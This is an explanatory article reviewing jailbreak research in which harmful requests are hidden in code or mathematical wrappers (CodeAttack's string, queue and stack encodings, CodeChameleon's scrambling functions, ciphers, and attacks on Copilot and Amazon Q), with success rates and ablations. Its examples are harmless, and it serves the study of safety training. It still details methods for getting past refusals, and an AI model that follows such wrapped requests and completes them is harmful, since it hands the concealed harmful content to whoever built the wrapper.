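# Jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as code to complete or mathematics to solve

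## Refusal training, jailbreaks and what a wrapper is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safety training taught it to refuse. Many jailbreaks use persuasion or pretence in ordinary sentences, while others hide the request inside a technical exercise. The attacker stores a forbidden request as data in a short computer program, or restates it as a problem in set theory or logic, and asks the model to finish the program or solve the problem. The finished program or solution contains the forbidden material. These attacks exploit the fact that a model learns to refuse late in training, after it can already read code and mathematics.

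### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, including source code and mathematics. Companies mostly keep their recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything about its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic documents 13.6%, and code from the hosting site GitHub 6.89%, or 409 billion tokens. Mathematical web pages and papers with their original notation add about 3.4%.

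The Olmo team then ran a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens to strengthen particular skills, with a very different mix of roughly 20% code and 19% mathematics. The proportions also vary between developers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives 12% code and 3% mathematics for the first stage of another open model, SmolLM3, and 6.1% and 1.3% for a third, Marin.

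After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training on example conversations, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers with a score. Refusal training is the part of this process that uses examples pairing a harmful request with a refusal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a "refusal mechanism", in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The success of the attacks below depends on whether the model recognizes the request as harmful.

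Safety examples are a small part of this later training too. In the example conversations for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million entries (4%) come from safety datasets, compared with about 669,000 for coding. Safety makes up about 6% of the paired answers. The reinforcement learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but have no safety category. A model may learn to refuse from a modest number of examples, so what the examples look like probably matters more than how many there are.

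One example is WildJailbreak, a safety dataset in Olmo 3. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the dataset's builders took direct harmful requests and had language models rewrite each one with two to seven disguising tactics, which they had found in real conversations between users and chatbots. They paired each disguised request with the refusal to its plain version, which yielded 82,728 examples. They also included 78,706 entries that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything odd. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) puts the whole set at about 262,000 entries and describes its disguises as "complex linguistic strategies".

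So even a dataset designed around disguises takes them from conversation. It contains thousands of tactics, and some may well involve code or strange formatting, so we can't claim that safety training includes neither. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) make a weaker claim in *CodeAttack*, that existing methods focus mainly on natural language. Outsiders can't check how far that still holds for the leading commercial models, because their safety data remains private.

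### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of why jailbreaks work. It tested attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, at the time the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and proposed two types of failure.

Competing objectives arise because a model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For example, a user may tell the model to open its reply with a cheerful agreement and then answer a harmful question. The model follows the instruction about the opening because it looks harmless, and a refusal would then be a very unlikely continuation. On 32 harmful requests, this trick got GPT-4 to give on-topic answers 22% of the time, compared with 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!".

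Mismatched generalization means that a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. For example, an attacker may write a harmful request in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 in pretraining, but their refusal examples probably don't include it. Wei and colleagues could not see the training data, so they inferred this gap from the models' behaviour. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on Wei and colleagues' pair of concepts, and attributes the mismatch to safety training that uses relatively little data and fits too closely to the patterns in it.

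Code and mathematical disguises fall mainly, but not exclusively, under mismatched generalization. A half-finished program may also push a model with extensive training in code completion to continue it, much as the cheerful-agreement trick does.

### The parts of a wrapper

A wrapper is the code or mathematical problem that hides a request so that it no longer looks like a plain request. Ren and colleagues divide their wrapper into "input encoding", "task understanding" and "output specification", which can be called encoding, decoding and output slot for short. The same division fits the mathematical attacks reasonably well.

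As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for recipes, and a user wants it to "write a recipe for lentil soup".

The encoding is the changed form of the request. In a code wrapper, the program might store each word of the request as a separate item in a list, so that "lentil" and "soup" appear on different lines and the words no longer form a sentence. In a mathematical wrapper, the attacker might define a set of kitchen actions and a property that an action has only if it helps to produce lentil soup.

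Decoding is the step in which the model recovers the original request. The program might include a function that joins the items of the list and stores the result as the name of a task. Usually no computer runs this program. The model reads the code and works out what the function would return. In the mathematical version, it has to translate the symbolic definitions back into kitchen terms. A model that fails at this step may write a tidy program about something else, which is neither a refusal nor a successful jailbreak.

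The output slot is the unfinished part that the model has to fill. In the program, it could be an empty list with a note that it should hold the steps of the task. In the mathematical problem, it could be an unknown sequence of actions that meets the conditions, which the model has to find and illustrate with a concrete example. To fill either slot correctly, the model has to write a recipe that includes rinsing the lentils, frying the onion and adding the stock.

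This last feature separates wrappers from two older kinds of jailbreak, role-play and ciphers. In role-play, the attacker states the request in plain words but surrounds it with a story, perhaps about a chef who ignores all rules. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 open models and 8 commercial ones, still counts role-play among the main methods for getting unsafe behaviour out of modern models. A cipher changes only how the request is written, so sending the soup request in Morse code is still asking for soup. Ren and colleagues argue on these grounds that ciphers remain in a "text environment" and may look less foreign to a model than to a person. A wrapper instead gives the model a technical job that looks legitimate, and doing the job correctly means answering the request.

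These categories overlap, since some wrappers use a cipher as their encoding, and researchers classify attacks in different ways. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts attacks by their dominant mechanism. It puts CodeAttack, the method of Ren and colleagues, in the same class as a famous role-play prompt called DAN, because both depend on a strategy that a human designed. It puts CipherChat, a 2023 attack that uses ciphers, in a class for attacks on specific weaknesses of a model. This is a sensible way to sort attacks by how people make them, but the form of the input seems more useful for explaining why a model fails to refuse, and in form CodeAttack has more in common with CipherChat than with DAN.

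### Measuring success

Nearly every experiment on these attacks reports an attack success rate: the number of harmful responses divided by the number of requests tested. If a model gives harmful answers to 130 of 520 requests, the rate is 25%. Mazeika and colleagues write the definition as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where each $x_i$ is one of $N$ test inputs, $f(x_i)$ is the model's response, and $y$ is the harmful behaviour that the attacker wants. The function $c$ returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. To get a figure for a whole test set, researchers average over all the behaviours in it.

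The function $c$ is the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another language model. A simple rule searches the response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the jailbreak as successful if it finds none. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared judges with human experts on 300 test cases. A rule of this kind agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best language model judge agreed 90.7% of the time.

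Wrappers make the judge's work harder because the answer arrives as code or as a mathematical solution. The definition Xu and colleagues use partly addresses this, since their judge receives the model's response with the original request and never sees the disguised version. In the soup example, it would assess whether the response amounts to a lentil soup recipe. A judge that compared the response with the wrapper could determine only that the model had finished a program. Ren and colleagues go further and extract the text from the output slot before passing it to their judge, GPT-4. In their check, GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of human raters 95% of the time.

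A success rate also depends on choices that are easy to miss. Ren and colleagues give their attack one try per request, while the rival methods in their comparison get between one and 32. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with judges that match phrases, the number of tokens a model may generate could change the rate by up to 30%. Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

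The requests come mostly from a few public test sets. AdvBench is the oldest in regular use. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* as 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, although later papers, including CodeAttack, give the number as 520. It contains near-duplicates, so researchers often use a selection of 50 distinct requests, especially for ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to measure its contribution). In a set of 50, each request changes the success rate by two percentage points.

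HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours, of which 400 involve only text and 110 include an image. Of the text behaviours, 200 are self-contained requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with a specific background text that makes the answer hard to find with a search engine. Mazeika and colleagues added the behaviours with background text because an answer that anyone can look up is weak evidence of the harm a model could do.

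JailbreakBench is smaller and more carefully balanced. It has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories and pairs each behaviour with a benign one on the same topic, so that researchers can also see whether a model or defence refuses too much. Chao and colleagues made sure every behaviour was unique and possible to carry out in text, which they say many earlier sets did not. They wrote 55% of the harmful behaviours themselves and took 18% from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Because the sets overlap, similar results on two of them are weaker confirmation than they appear.

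## Requests stored as program data: CodeAttack

In early 2023, a few program variables were enough to get forbidden requests past OpenAI's defences. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* that language models behave more like computer programs as they get better at following instructions. ChatGPT could store text under a name, join two stored texts, carry out instructions in order, and choose between instructions according to a condition. These abilities let a user write a small program inside a prompt, and hackers have decades of experience hiding things in programs.

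Attackers have long broken malicious code into pieces that each look harmless and let the target computer reassemble them. Kang and colleagues did the same with sentences. In the soup example, a user would store "write a recipe for" in one variable and "lentil soup" in another, then ask the model to join the two and respond to the result. The complete request never appears in the prompt, so a filter that looks for it may find nothing. The actual prompts Kang and colleagues used also included role-play, describing an imaginary model without filters and asking what it would reply. The results do not separate the effect of the role-play from that of the variables.

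The experiment covered 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product endorsements. An attack succeeded if it passed OpenAI's prompt and output filters and the model gave a useful reply. Thirteen scenarios, including every scam and endorsement, got through without an attack. Splitting the request worked in 11 of the other 12 (92%). Two methods that used no code, misspelling sensitive words and setting the request in a story, worked in all 12, but a difference of one means very little with so few scenarios.

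Kang and colleagues also argued that prompt filters have a built-in limit. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict what every possible program will do, and the same limit seems to apply to a model that follows programs. The proof doesn't rule out predicting simple programs, though, and a filter could easily join two short strings before checking them. OpenAI blocked many of the exact prompts after Kang and colleagues reported them in January 2023, but modified versions still worked.

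### The parts of CodeAttack

Ren and colleagues made the whole prompt an unfinished program for the target model to complete, without the imaginary model. They wrote the program once, and only the stored request changes between uses. CodeAttack therefore takes less computation than most rival methods, which repeatedly revise their prompts in response to the target model's replies. Because the program is already written, an attacker does not need to know how to code.

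The encoding uses one of three common ways to store data. For the soup request, the program would store the following items:

| Encoding | What the program stores, in order |
|---|---|
| String | "write a recipe for lentil soup" |
| Queue | "write", "a", "recipe", "for", "lentil", "soup" |
| Stack | "soup", "lentil", "for", "recipe", "a", "write" |

A string holds the request in one piece, so anyone who reads the program can see it. The queue version starts with an empty list and adds one word per line. A queue releases items in the order they were added, so the words keep their normal order. A stack releases the newest item first, so the words must be added in reverse to come out as a sentence. Ren and colleagues rank the string closest to natural language and the stack furthest from it, though this ranking rests on intuition.

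The decoding function comes with a name and a short description, but the model has to write the code inside it. That code depends on the encoding. For a queue, it joins the words with spaces, and for a stack, it takes the words off the top one at a time and then joins them. For a string, it has almost nothing to do.

Ren and colleagues used a function here so that the same program structure could handle different encodings, and so that the prompt would look more like the code that models see in training, where an unfinished function is meant to be completed.

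The output slot is a list with several blank entries and a comment (a note in ordinary English that a computer ignores) asking for the detailed steps of the task. In the program, the steps that the model writes there are only the list's starting values. Setting starting values is routine in programming, and Ren and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely includes this kind of work.

### Success rates for strings, queues and stacks

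Ren and colleagues ran their main experiment on eight models, using the 520 requests of AdvBench. The OpenAI models were GPT-3.5 and the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-4. The Anthropic models were Claude-2 and one they label Claude-1, which was actually the lighter Claude Instant. The Meta models were Llama-2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and CodeLlama-70b, a version of the larger Llama-2 trained further on code.

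These are all 2023 models except CodeLlama-70b, which came out on January 29, 2024, according to an update to Meta's *Introducing Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding* (2023). The rates below are therefore weak evidence about current systems. Liang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *CodeMimicry*, got an average rate of only 28% when they ran CodeAttack on eight newer models.

Ren and colleagues tried each request once, with the models' randomness set to zero. They extracted the text from the output list before GPT-4 judged it, which was a sensible precaution. When they had GPT-3.5 grade its own responses, it rated 40% of them harmful in their original code form and 84% after extraction.

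| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7b | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70b | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70b | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

CodeAttack gets past the safeguards of every model at least 80% of the time, but only if one picks the best encoding for each model. Ren and colleagues put the figure at more than 80% for all the models, although the June version of GPT-4 is at exactly 80%. No single encoding comes close to 80% on every model. Stacks reach only 54% on Llama-2-7b and 70% on Llama-2-70b, while queues reach 36% or less on Claude-2 and both versions of GPT-4. An attacker would have to know in advance which encoding suits which model, or make extra attempts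 to find out. The 78% average for stacks is a fairer measure of what one fixed prompt design could do.

Ren and colleagues concluded from the rising averages that safety training generalizes less well as the encoding moves away from natural language. But most of the rise comes from Claude-2 and the two versions of GPT-4, whose results fit this explanation well. They gave harmful answers to at most 24% of requests in string form and at least 80% in stack form.

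GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama-70b do not fit this pattern. They gave harmful answers to around nine in ten requests stored as strings, even though the harmful sentence appeared word for word in the prompt. For these models, the unfinished program was apparently enough, and scrambling the words did not make the attack more successful.

Earlier attacks did much worse than CodeAttack on Anthropic's models, where none in the comparison got above 4%. Ren and colleagues copied most of these attacks' figures from the original papers, so the conditions differ, but they ran CipherChat themselves and got an average of 9%. CodeAttack's advantage is less clear on the June version of GPT-4, where CipherChat reached 39% and PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting the request until another complies, reached 54%. CodeAttack beat both when it used a stack, but scored lower than either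 with a string or a queue.

### What the function and the list contribute

Ren and colleagues ran their ablations on four of the models, using the 50-request selection from AdvBench. The standard versions of the attack scored within four percentage points of what they scored on all 520 requests, so the smaller set seems to be a reasonable stand-in.

In one test they removed the decoding function and used a comment to tell the model to reassemble the request. In another they removed the output list and used a comment to ask for detailed steps. The table gives the success rate with the comment alone, then with the code structure.

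| Part tested | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (November) | Claude-1 | Claude-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding function, string | 94% → 90% | 2% → 12% | 60% → 92% | 2% → 24% |
| Decoding function, queue | 88% → 90% | 4% → 32% | 74% → 86% | 34% → 36% |
| Output list, string | 82% → 90% | 6% → 12% | 42% → 92% | 10% → 24% |

When the request was stored as a string, adding the decoding function raised Claude-2's harmful answers from 1 to 12 out of 50. When the request was stored in a queue, adding the function raised them only from 17 to 18. For Claude-2, breaking up the sentence therefore seems to have much of the same effect as the function. The November version of GPT-4, by contrast, almost never gave a harmful answer unless the prompt included the function, and its rate was highest when the prompt had both the function and the queue.

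The output list raised the rate on all four models. The effect was largest on Claude-1, which went from 21 harmful answers to 46, and smallest on GPT-4, which went from three to six. The standard version of the attack also has a comment describing what the list should contain, so the test measures the effect of adding code to an English instruction. It doesn't show whether code would work without one.

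Ren and colleagues take both results as evidence that safety training transfers poorly to prompts that resemble code. The attack also became stronger when they put an unrelated sorting program in front of it. Their explanation is plausible, but the list may also work because its blank entries, labelled as steps, leave no obvious place for a refusal. That would make the attack partly a case of competing objectives. The ablation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

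### The choice of programming language

Ren and colleagues then had GPT-4 translate the Python program into C++ and Go, and stored the request as a string in each version. The attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 was already 90% or more in Python and hardly changed in the other languages. Against the November version of GPT-4, it rose from 12% in Python to 16% in C++ and 40% in Go. Against Claude-2, it rose from 24% in Python to 72% in C++ and 74% in Go.

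Their explanation is that models see less of some languages in training, and that safety behaviour generalizes less well to the rarer ones. Public collections of code do contain less Go than Python. For example, version 1.1 of the collection described in *The Stack* (2022) had about 80 gigabytes of permissively licensed Python after near-duplicates were removed, compared with 32 of Go and 1.75 of Julia, a language for scientific computing. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows whether the training data of GPT-4 and Claude-2 had similar proportions.

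The rarity of the programming language is a poor explanation for Claude-2's results. Switching to C++ produced nearly the whole increase, yet Ren and colleagues name C++, like Python, as one of the more popular languages. Rarity explains GPT-4's results better, since only Go made much difference there.

The translations also differ in more than language. The Go program that Ren and colleagues print sends the stored text through a channel, a feature for passing data between parts of a program that run at the same time, and then rebuilds the text piece by piece. The Python program just calls the decoding function. Some of Go's advantage could come from these extra steps, and testing that would require a closer translation.

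CodeMimicry, a more recent attack by Liang and colleagues, does not show this pattern. It uses a second language model to write the unfinished program and revise it after each failure, with up to five attempts per request. Against Llama 3.3 70B, a later Meta model, it succeeded on 98% of 50 AdvBench requests when the program was in Python, Julia or Java, and on 96% when it was in Go.

Because the success rates are all close to 100%, the number of attempts is a better way to compare languages. Python needed the fewest, an average of 1.18 per request, compared with 1.44 for Julia and 1.58 for Go and Java. If rare languages made a model easier to attack, Julia should have needed fewer attempts than Python. These results come from a different attack on a different model, so they don't refute the results for Claude-2 and GPT-4, but they suggest that rare languages don't generally help an attacker.

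### Failures that are not refusals

Ren and colleagues sort responses into harmful answers, refusals, and helpful, harmless programs. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model recognized the request and refused, or that it misread the program.

GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and the Llama-2 models often misread requests stored in stacks. They had trouble putting the reversed words back in order and tended to take the first word as the entire task. Given the soup request, such a model would decide that its task was "write" and might fill the list with general advice on writing. Ren and colleagues say this is why Llama-2-7b fell from 88% with a queue to 54% with a stack. The lower figure probably reflects confusion more than caution, so it is not good evidence that safety training works better against stacks.

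GPT-4 and Claude-2 tended to swap the task for a harmless one when a comment replaced the decoding function. In one case, the stored request was for a fake news article that could cause panic, and the finished program contained a list of healthy eating habits. Claude-1 more often kept the original task and added ethical steps to it. Ren and colleagues attribute these responses to safety training. That seems right for the swapped tasks at least, since a model that merely misread a request for fake news would be unlikely to list healthy eating habits.

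A judge that searches only for refusal phrases would count both kinds of failure as successful jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues avoided this error by counting an attack as successful only if the response directly fulfilled the original request.

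## Requests scrambled by a custom function: CodeChameleon

CodeAttack requires the model to write the code that restores the request, and some models got this wrong. *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead puts a finished decoding function in the prompt, so an attacker can scramble the request in any way that a short program can undo.

The supplied function also removes a weakness of cipher attacks, which work only if the model can already decode the cipher. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) introduced CipherChat in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* and had people check 50 replies per cipher. With the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, GPT-4 gave a natural and relevant reply 94% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and the three Llama-2 models never did. A cipher the researchers invented by pairing letters at random failed even with more than ten worked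 examples in the prompt. They concluded that models depend on pretraining to read letter ciphers but can follow invented rules about whole words.

### Four ways to reorder a request

CodeChameleon scrambles requests by rearranging whole words. Lv and colleagues wrote four pairs of Python functions, each with one function to scramble the request and one to restore it. The simplest scrambling function reverses the word order. Another sorts the words from shortest to longest and labels each with its original position. A third lists the words in odd positions, followed by those in even positions. The last arranges the words in a binary tree, in which each item has at most two branches below it.

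To build the tree for the soup request, the function puts a word from the middle, "recipe", at the top. The words before it go to the left and those after it to the right, and the function splits each group in the same way.

```
         recipe
        /      \
    write      lentil
        \      /    \
         a   for    soup
```

To recover the sentence, the reader starts at the top of the tree and, at each word, reads everything to its left, then the word itself, then everything to its right. This gives "write a recipe for lentil soup". The tree appears in the prompt as nested text with a label for every branch.

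All four methods leave the words intact. A filter for the word "lentil" would still find it, and a person could probably guess the request without decoding it.

### Decoding without running the function

As in CodeAttack, no computer runs the decoding function, so the model has to predict what it would return.

Models can still find it hard to predict a program's output without running it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested this on 371 Python and C++ programs. On the shorter inputs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 93.0% of the time with high reasoning, but only 46.2% with minimal reasoning. Most of those programs solve difficult contest problems, so they are much harder to follow than a function that rearranges a dozen words. But Lv and colleagues measured decoding on the Llama-2 models, which are far weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol.

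Lv and colleagues checked the decoded requests with a rule that accepted only text identical to the original, and with GPT-4, which judged whether the decoded request had the same aim or meaning. Depending on the model and the reordering, the Llama-2 models recovered the exact text in 0% to 14% of cases and the meaning in 86% to 97%. Lv and colleagues say the aims were similar more than 90% of the time. The average is 91%, but five of the twelve figures are below 90%.

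Because so few outputs matched exactly, the models were probably guessing a likely sentence more than tracing the code. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, tested this more directly on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They wrote 20 harmless sentences in ten ciphers, then made a second set with random characters in place of the original ones, so that correct decoding produced gibberish. A program applying the rules would do equally well on both sets. The models' success rate fell by an average of 22.75% on the second set, so they were relying partly on their knowledge of English. The researchers also noticed that partly decoded sentences often stayed close to the original.

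A jailbreak can work if the model recovers only the meaning of a scrambled request, not its exact wording. When Handa and colleagues reversed the letters within each word of 50 AdvBench requests, Gemini decoded 8% of them correctly but gave harmful answers to 66%. Their prompts also included a sentence that nudged the model towards a harmful answer, and some of these sentences hinted at the subject, so some of the harmful answers may not have depended on decoding at all.

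Stronger models have less need to guess. In *FlipAttack*, Liu, He and colleagues (2024) reversed 200 harmless prompts and asked models to restore them. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each matched the originals more than 95% of the time. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini recovered over 97% of the text enciphered with an attacker-defined cipher and with every other cipher tested except Vigenère.

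### The unfinished class and the main results

CodeChameleon's wrapper is a class, a programming structure that bundles data with the functions that work on it. The class describes a general problem solver that analyses the problem by calling the decoding function, breaks the problem into smaller tasks, and then works out a solution to each task. Lv and colleagues borrowed this sequence from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to reason in steps.

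The wrapper has two output slots that the model has to complete, a plan and a solution. For the soup request, the plan might list preparing the vegetables and simmering the lentils, and the solution would add quantities and cooking times.

The class comes with instructions in ordinary English. Among other things, they forbid words common in refusals, a technique Lv and colleagues took from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. CodeChameleon therefore also relies on competing objectives.

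Lv and colleagues tested the attack on 820 requests: the 520 in AdvBench, 200 from ShadowAlignment and 100 from MaliciousInstruct. The seven target models were three sizes of Llama-2, two sizes of the open chatbot Vicuna, and the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

CodeChameleon's average success rate was 77.5%. The best of the six rival attacks, AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts by mutation and selection, averaged 48.6%. On GPT-4, CodeChameleon reached 86.6%, compared with 57.6% for CipherChat, the strongest rival on that model. It did less well on the Vicuna models, where at least four of the six rivals beat it. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker coding ability.

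These rates depend on a fairly loose definition of success. GPT-4 judged the responses and counted one as a success if the model neither refused nor steered its answer towards what OpenAI's usage policy allows. A vague or inaccurate answer could meet both criteria. GPT-4 seems to have applied them reliably, since it agreed with the majority view of three of the researchers on 93 of 100 responses. CodeAttack's judge applied a stricter test, so the two attacks' rates on GPT-4 don't show which is stronger. Liu and colleagues have since measured an average success rate of 56.6% for CodeChameleon, and Liang and colleagues 85%, each on a different set of eight models.

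### Hiding the request and making it recoverable

Lv and colleagues theorize that a model first checks the intent of a request and then answers it. CodeChameleon therefore scrambles the request to hide it and supplies a decoding function so that the model can recover it. To separate the two effects, they ran an ablation on the Llama-2 models that compared the plain request, the scrambled request alone, and the scrambled request with its decoding function. They tried each version inside the class and inside a text instruction that asked in English for the same plan and solution.

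Lv and colleagues report that scrambling raised the success rate by 24 percentage points in the text instruction and 63 points in the code. Removing the decoding function lowered the rate by 39, 47 and 30.5 points on the three models.

The 63-point increase must be the difference between the plain request and the complete attack, including the decoding function. The highest success rate for any complete version of the attack on a Llama-2 model was 86.5%, and subtracting the loss from removing the function leaves no model above 48%, so scrambling alone can't have added 63 points. If the figure is an average over the three models, as it seems to be, scrambling alone added about 24 points and the function added the other 39 or so.

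This division is only rough because the two contributions aren't independent, since the function has nothing to decode until the request is scrambled. Scrambling without a function also makes the request harder to recognize as harmful, which helps the attack, but harder to understand, which hurts it. Lv and colleagues do not report how many failed attempts were refusals and how many were misreadings, which would have helped to separate these effects.

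Besides aiding decoding, the function may strengthen the attack by making the prompt look more like code, which could account for some of the 39 points. Adding a function strengthened CodeAttack against Claude-2 even when the request was stored in plain order. Explaining the reordering in an English sentence instead of a function would have been a useful control.

The class itself made a large difference. Both the code and text versions of the complete attack supplied a decoding function and banned refusal words, but the code version gained far more over the plain request. This may be because the text version ends in an ordinary written answer, where models have had the most training in refusing. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the text version also told the model that the request would help people, but that should have made the text version more persuasive.

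The four reorderings give another way to separate hiding from recovery. The figures below are averages over the three Llama-2 models.

| Reordering | Exact text recovered | Meaning recovered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse order | 3% | 89% | 60% |
| Word length | 6% | 95% | 69% |
| Odd and even positions | 3% | 93% | 77% |
| Binary tree | 4% | 87% | 79% |

The models recovered the meaning about equally often from all four scrambling methods, but the attack success rates differed by up to 19 percentage points. The binary tree was the hardest to decode, yet it made the most successful attack. The gap was wider on the largest Llama-2 model, which understood 90% of reversed requests and 88% of trees but gave harmful answers to 46.2% of the reversed requests and 74.5% of the trees. Differences in understanding can't explain this gap, so the tree probably hides the request better.

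It is less clear why some reorderings hide a request better than others. Lv and colleagues say that word length and the binary tree conceal the most and work best, but the odd-and-even method beat word length on two of the three models. It also produces an ordinary-looking string of words, without the labels and brackets that the other two add. The main results for the Llama-2 models are within 0.2 points of the binary tree's results, so the headline average probably reflects the best of the four reorderings rather than a typical one.

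In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) gradually varied the difficulty of a code to study the balance between hiding a request and keeping it recoverable. They replaced letters at random, changing anywhere from 0, which leaves plain English, to all 26, and taught the model each new code with ten example translations in the prompt. This worked on newer models, although Yuan and colleagues had failed with a similar idea a year earlier.

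On 35 HarmBench requests, with six attempts at each, the attack worked best against Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini when a moderate number of letters changed. Changing too few or too many weakened it. With too few changes, the request was presumably still close enough to English for the model to recognize it as harmful. Models that could not learn a code produced jumbled text or short, useless replies.

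Huang and colleagues tested the trade-off more cleanly than CodeChameleon's ablation did, because they changed one quantity in small steps instead of removing whole parts of the prompt. But their models also had to answer in the code, so some of the failures at the hardest settings may have come from trouble writing the code rather than reading the request. CodeChameleon avoids this problem because the model decodes a short request and then answers in ordinary words.

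## Inline completion tools: GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q

An inline completion tool works inside a code editor and suggests the next few lines while the programmer types. Almost all of its input is unfinished code, which a chatbot receives only occasionally. An attacker therefore doesn't have to disguise a request as a programming task, because the tool already treats everything it receives as one.

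The best-known inline completion tool is GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's code-hosting company. Amazon Q Developer is a rival from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Both names also cover chat assistants and agents (systems that carry out longer tasks by editing files and running commands). Most recent safety tests cover chat and agents, and their results may not apply to inline suggestions.

### How the tool builds its prompt

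With a completion tool, the programmer usually writes no prompt. According to GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, Copilot takes the code around the cursor, adds context such as snippets from other open files, and sends the result to a language model. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also lists file paths and the project's structure as context. The model uses the code before and after the cursor to predict what belongs in between. The editor shows this prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore.

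This gives an attacker more places to put a request. A file name or a line in another file can end up in the model's input, although neither looks like a message addressed to the model.

The tool also has to be fast. Copilot's average response time is under 200 milliseconds, according to the QCon speaker page for David Cheney, a GitHub engineer who spoke at the software conference in November 2024. GitHub found that larger models were accurate but too slow to use in an editor for a related feature that predicts the programmer's next edit. Safety checks have to fit into the same fraction of a second. Microsoft describes one filter for attempts to manipulate the prompt and another for toxic content, but a second large model that reasoned about every suggestion would probably take too long.

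### Four places to put a request

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of these tools in *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, which the AAAI conference published in April 2025. They tested Copilot 1.211.0 and Amazon Q 1.12.0, both from 2024, on 80 harmful requests in four categories. They ran each request five times, for a total of 400 attempts per attack on each tool.

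One attack put the request in the name of a file and let the tool fill in the contents. It worked on Copilot 72.5% of the time. In the soup example, the file's name would ask for the recipe. Another attack put the request in a different file of the same project, so that it reached the model only as context. This worked on Copilot 52.3% of the time. The rate may be lower partly because the tool sometimes did not pick up the relevant text, and those failures would not show that its safeguards worked.

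The most effective attack turned the request into a variable name and added a few neutral words like those that begin an answer. It succeeded 99.4% of the time on Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q. A more complex version split the request across several variables that the program joined together, much as Kang and colleagues had done with ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues also tested both versions on OpenAI's general GPT models, and those results are relevant to whether stronger coding models are more vulnerable.

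The variable name barely hid the request, since anyone reading the file could understand it. CodeAttack's string version also left the request readable, and it also worked well on some models. Whatever filters Copilot had in 2024 stopped almost none of these attempts. Amazon Q did better, but it is hard to say why without knowing how many of the failed attempts were refused and how many just produced ordinary code.

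### The words that begin an answer

The neutral opening words mattered more than the variable. When Cheng and colleagues removed them, the success rate fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on Copilot and from 46.3% to 5.0% on Amazon Q. They concluded that the words move the tool from writing code to answering questions. Without them, even when a variable is named after lentil soup, the natural way to continue is with more code.

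If that is right, the tools may have produced harmless code without the opening words because they did not process the variable's name as a request, much as some models misinterpret CodeAttack's stacks. The low rates in that condition would then not be evidence of safety training.

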